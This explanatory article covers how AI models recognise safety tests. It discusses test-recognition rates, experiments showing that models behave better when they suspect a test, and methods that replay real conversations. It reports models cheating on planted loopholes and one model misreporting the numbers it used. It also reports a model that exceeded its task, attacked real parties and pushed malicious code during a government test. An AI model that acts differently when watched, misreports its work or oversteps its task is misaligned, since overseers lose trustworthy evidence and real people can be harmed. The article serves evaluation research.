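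Bloom, which Anthropic released in the same year, starts from a behaviour instead of a situation. Given a description of the behaviour and perhaps some examples, a model works out what counts as the behaviour, writes scenarios meant to elicit it, and runs them. A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10 for the behaviour, and Bloom reports the share that score at least 7. The judge can also score realism, so that a developer can discard implausible scenarios.

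Anthropic compared possible judges with human labels on 40 conversations. The best, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores. Bloom also distinguished nine out of ten models with a deliberately trained quirk from an ordinary model. These results check the judge and whether the scenarios can bring out a known behaviour, but they don't show how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. If a model misbehaves in 30% of scenarios written to provoke it, its rate in ordinary use might be 3% or one in a million, depending on how often such situations arise, which nobody knows.

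### How often models recognise a test

Published figures on recognition differ enormously, partly because they measure different things.

| Model and setting | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| o3, early in reinforcement learning, alignment tests | States that it may be in an alignment test | 2% |
| o3, later in the same training | The same | 20.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's automated audits | Internal signals link recognition to a specific choice | 43% |
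| Claude Mythos 5.2 before release, UK government test | Considers that it may be in an alignment test | 96% |
| OpenAI's coding agent Codex, internal use | Reasons about grading or oversight outside the task | about 0.01% |

The figures for o3 and Codex come from OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). The rise during o3's training is striking because that stage contained no alignment tasks. On tests of ability, the share of attempts in which o3 mentioned an alignment test stayed at zero. The Codex figure can't be compared directly with the others, but it suggests that such reasoning is much rarer in ordinary use than in tests.

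cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses the 43% figure, which is up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier Claude models. A model with tools for examining internal activity reviewed each conversation, and a judge scored what it found. cheema's complaint is that Anthropic does not report whether recognition made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

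The 96% comes from *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). A model can consider the possibility of a test much more often than it acts on it, so the two figures for Mythos 5.2 don't conflict. UK AISI also finds that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so counts based on what models write may miss a growing share of cases. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports similar findings by Neo Research for Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

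### Whether recognition changes behaviour

To check whether a model behaves better because it recognises a test, experimenters can change what it believes while keeping the task the same. Hobbhahn's talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) describes an experiment that Anthropic ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the experimenters weakened internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. This suggests that recognising tests had made the model look better behaved, although weakening the features may also have had other effects.

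A simpler method is to tell the model that it is in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task with a planted loophole, saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated on most of peralice's other planted loopholes, but it did exploit a command-line task whose grader had real, unplanned flaws. The work took only a couple of days and peralice calls it tentative, but it suggests that planted loopholes have a serious weakness, because a model may learn to leave obvious traps alone and still exploit accidental loopholes.

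peralice also came close to dismissing some of the cheating that did occur. The grader had marked a few attempts as cheating, but Fable 5.2's account of them sounded so honest that the grader seemed to be wrong. The code showed that the model had misreported the numbers it used.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared decisions in long test tasks, where an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle, with similar decisions in real use of OpenAI's models. All six models made the right decision less often in the tests than in real use. Telling a model only that it was in a test did not change its performance significantly. Telling it the test's true purpose changed its performance substantially, and telling it a false purpose changed it substantially in the opposite direction.

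A model that tries to do what a test rewards will look better behaved than it is if it guesses the test's purpose correctly, and worse if it guesses wrong. This could explain why Sonnet 4.5 looked better in tests and OpenAI's models looked worse. It may also explain peralice's result, since the added line revealed that the test was about behaviour. A developer therefore can't correct for models recognising tests by assuming every score is too favourable.

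A lower rate of recognition is also ambiguous. In an OpenAI test of whether a model will falsify a log, o3 reasoned about grading or oversight in 54.9% of attempts late in this stage of training, and the released model did so in 2.7%. The rate of misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet say whether the model learned to behave well for the right reasons or stopped writing down what it was thinking.

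### When the model is wrong about being tested

A UK AISI test in July 2026 shows the danger of discounting bad behaviour when a model believes that nothing is real. Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but had access to the real internet. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

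Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

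Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognised the test.

### More realistic tests or evidence from real use

One response is to make tests so realistic that models can't tell them from ordinary work. Igor Ivanov, who wrote a set of such tests called LURE, says they were indistinguishable from real data. He adds that it would be acceptable for models to always suspect a test. If they were equally suspicious in real use, a test would still show how they behave there.

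*The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that making tests more realistic only moves the difficulty, because a developer can't know that a test is realistic enough without knowing that the model behaves the same way in real use. Counting how often the model mentions tests, or reading its internal activity, gives an indirect measure, but someone has to check that measure against data from real use too. Removing an obvious giveaway is still an improvement, but a model's failure to mention a test can't establish that the test worked.

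To bring testing closer to real use, OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* (2026) has a new model continue real conversations that users had with an earlier model, with identifying details removed. Nobody has to invent scenarios, and the mix of conversations roughly matches real use. Outside researchers don't have such data, so OpenAI also tested a public substitute, the WildChat collection. Five OpenAI models wrote new final replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations. A judge model graded the replies in 19 categories of misbehaviour, and OpenAI compared the rates with its estimates from real use. OpenAI warns that older public conversations may not bring out current failures, because people now use AI differently.

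Replay is weakest for rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in one conversation in 10,000, there would be about 10 real cases among 100,000 replays. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000 would add about 100 false cases, which a person would have to separate from the real ones. Replay also can't include an opportunity that no earlier user gave a model, such as access to a power station's controls. And developers can't wait for evidence from real use when the first case could be a disaster.

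Written scenarios are therefore still necessary for rare and dangerous situations, while real use is the better source for common ones. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, simulated deployment and adversarial audits. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison measures the same kind of decision in tests and in real use, so it can show how far a test's results differ from real use for decisions that agents already face often. It can't show this for decisions that agents have never faced outside a test, because there is no real use to compare with.
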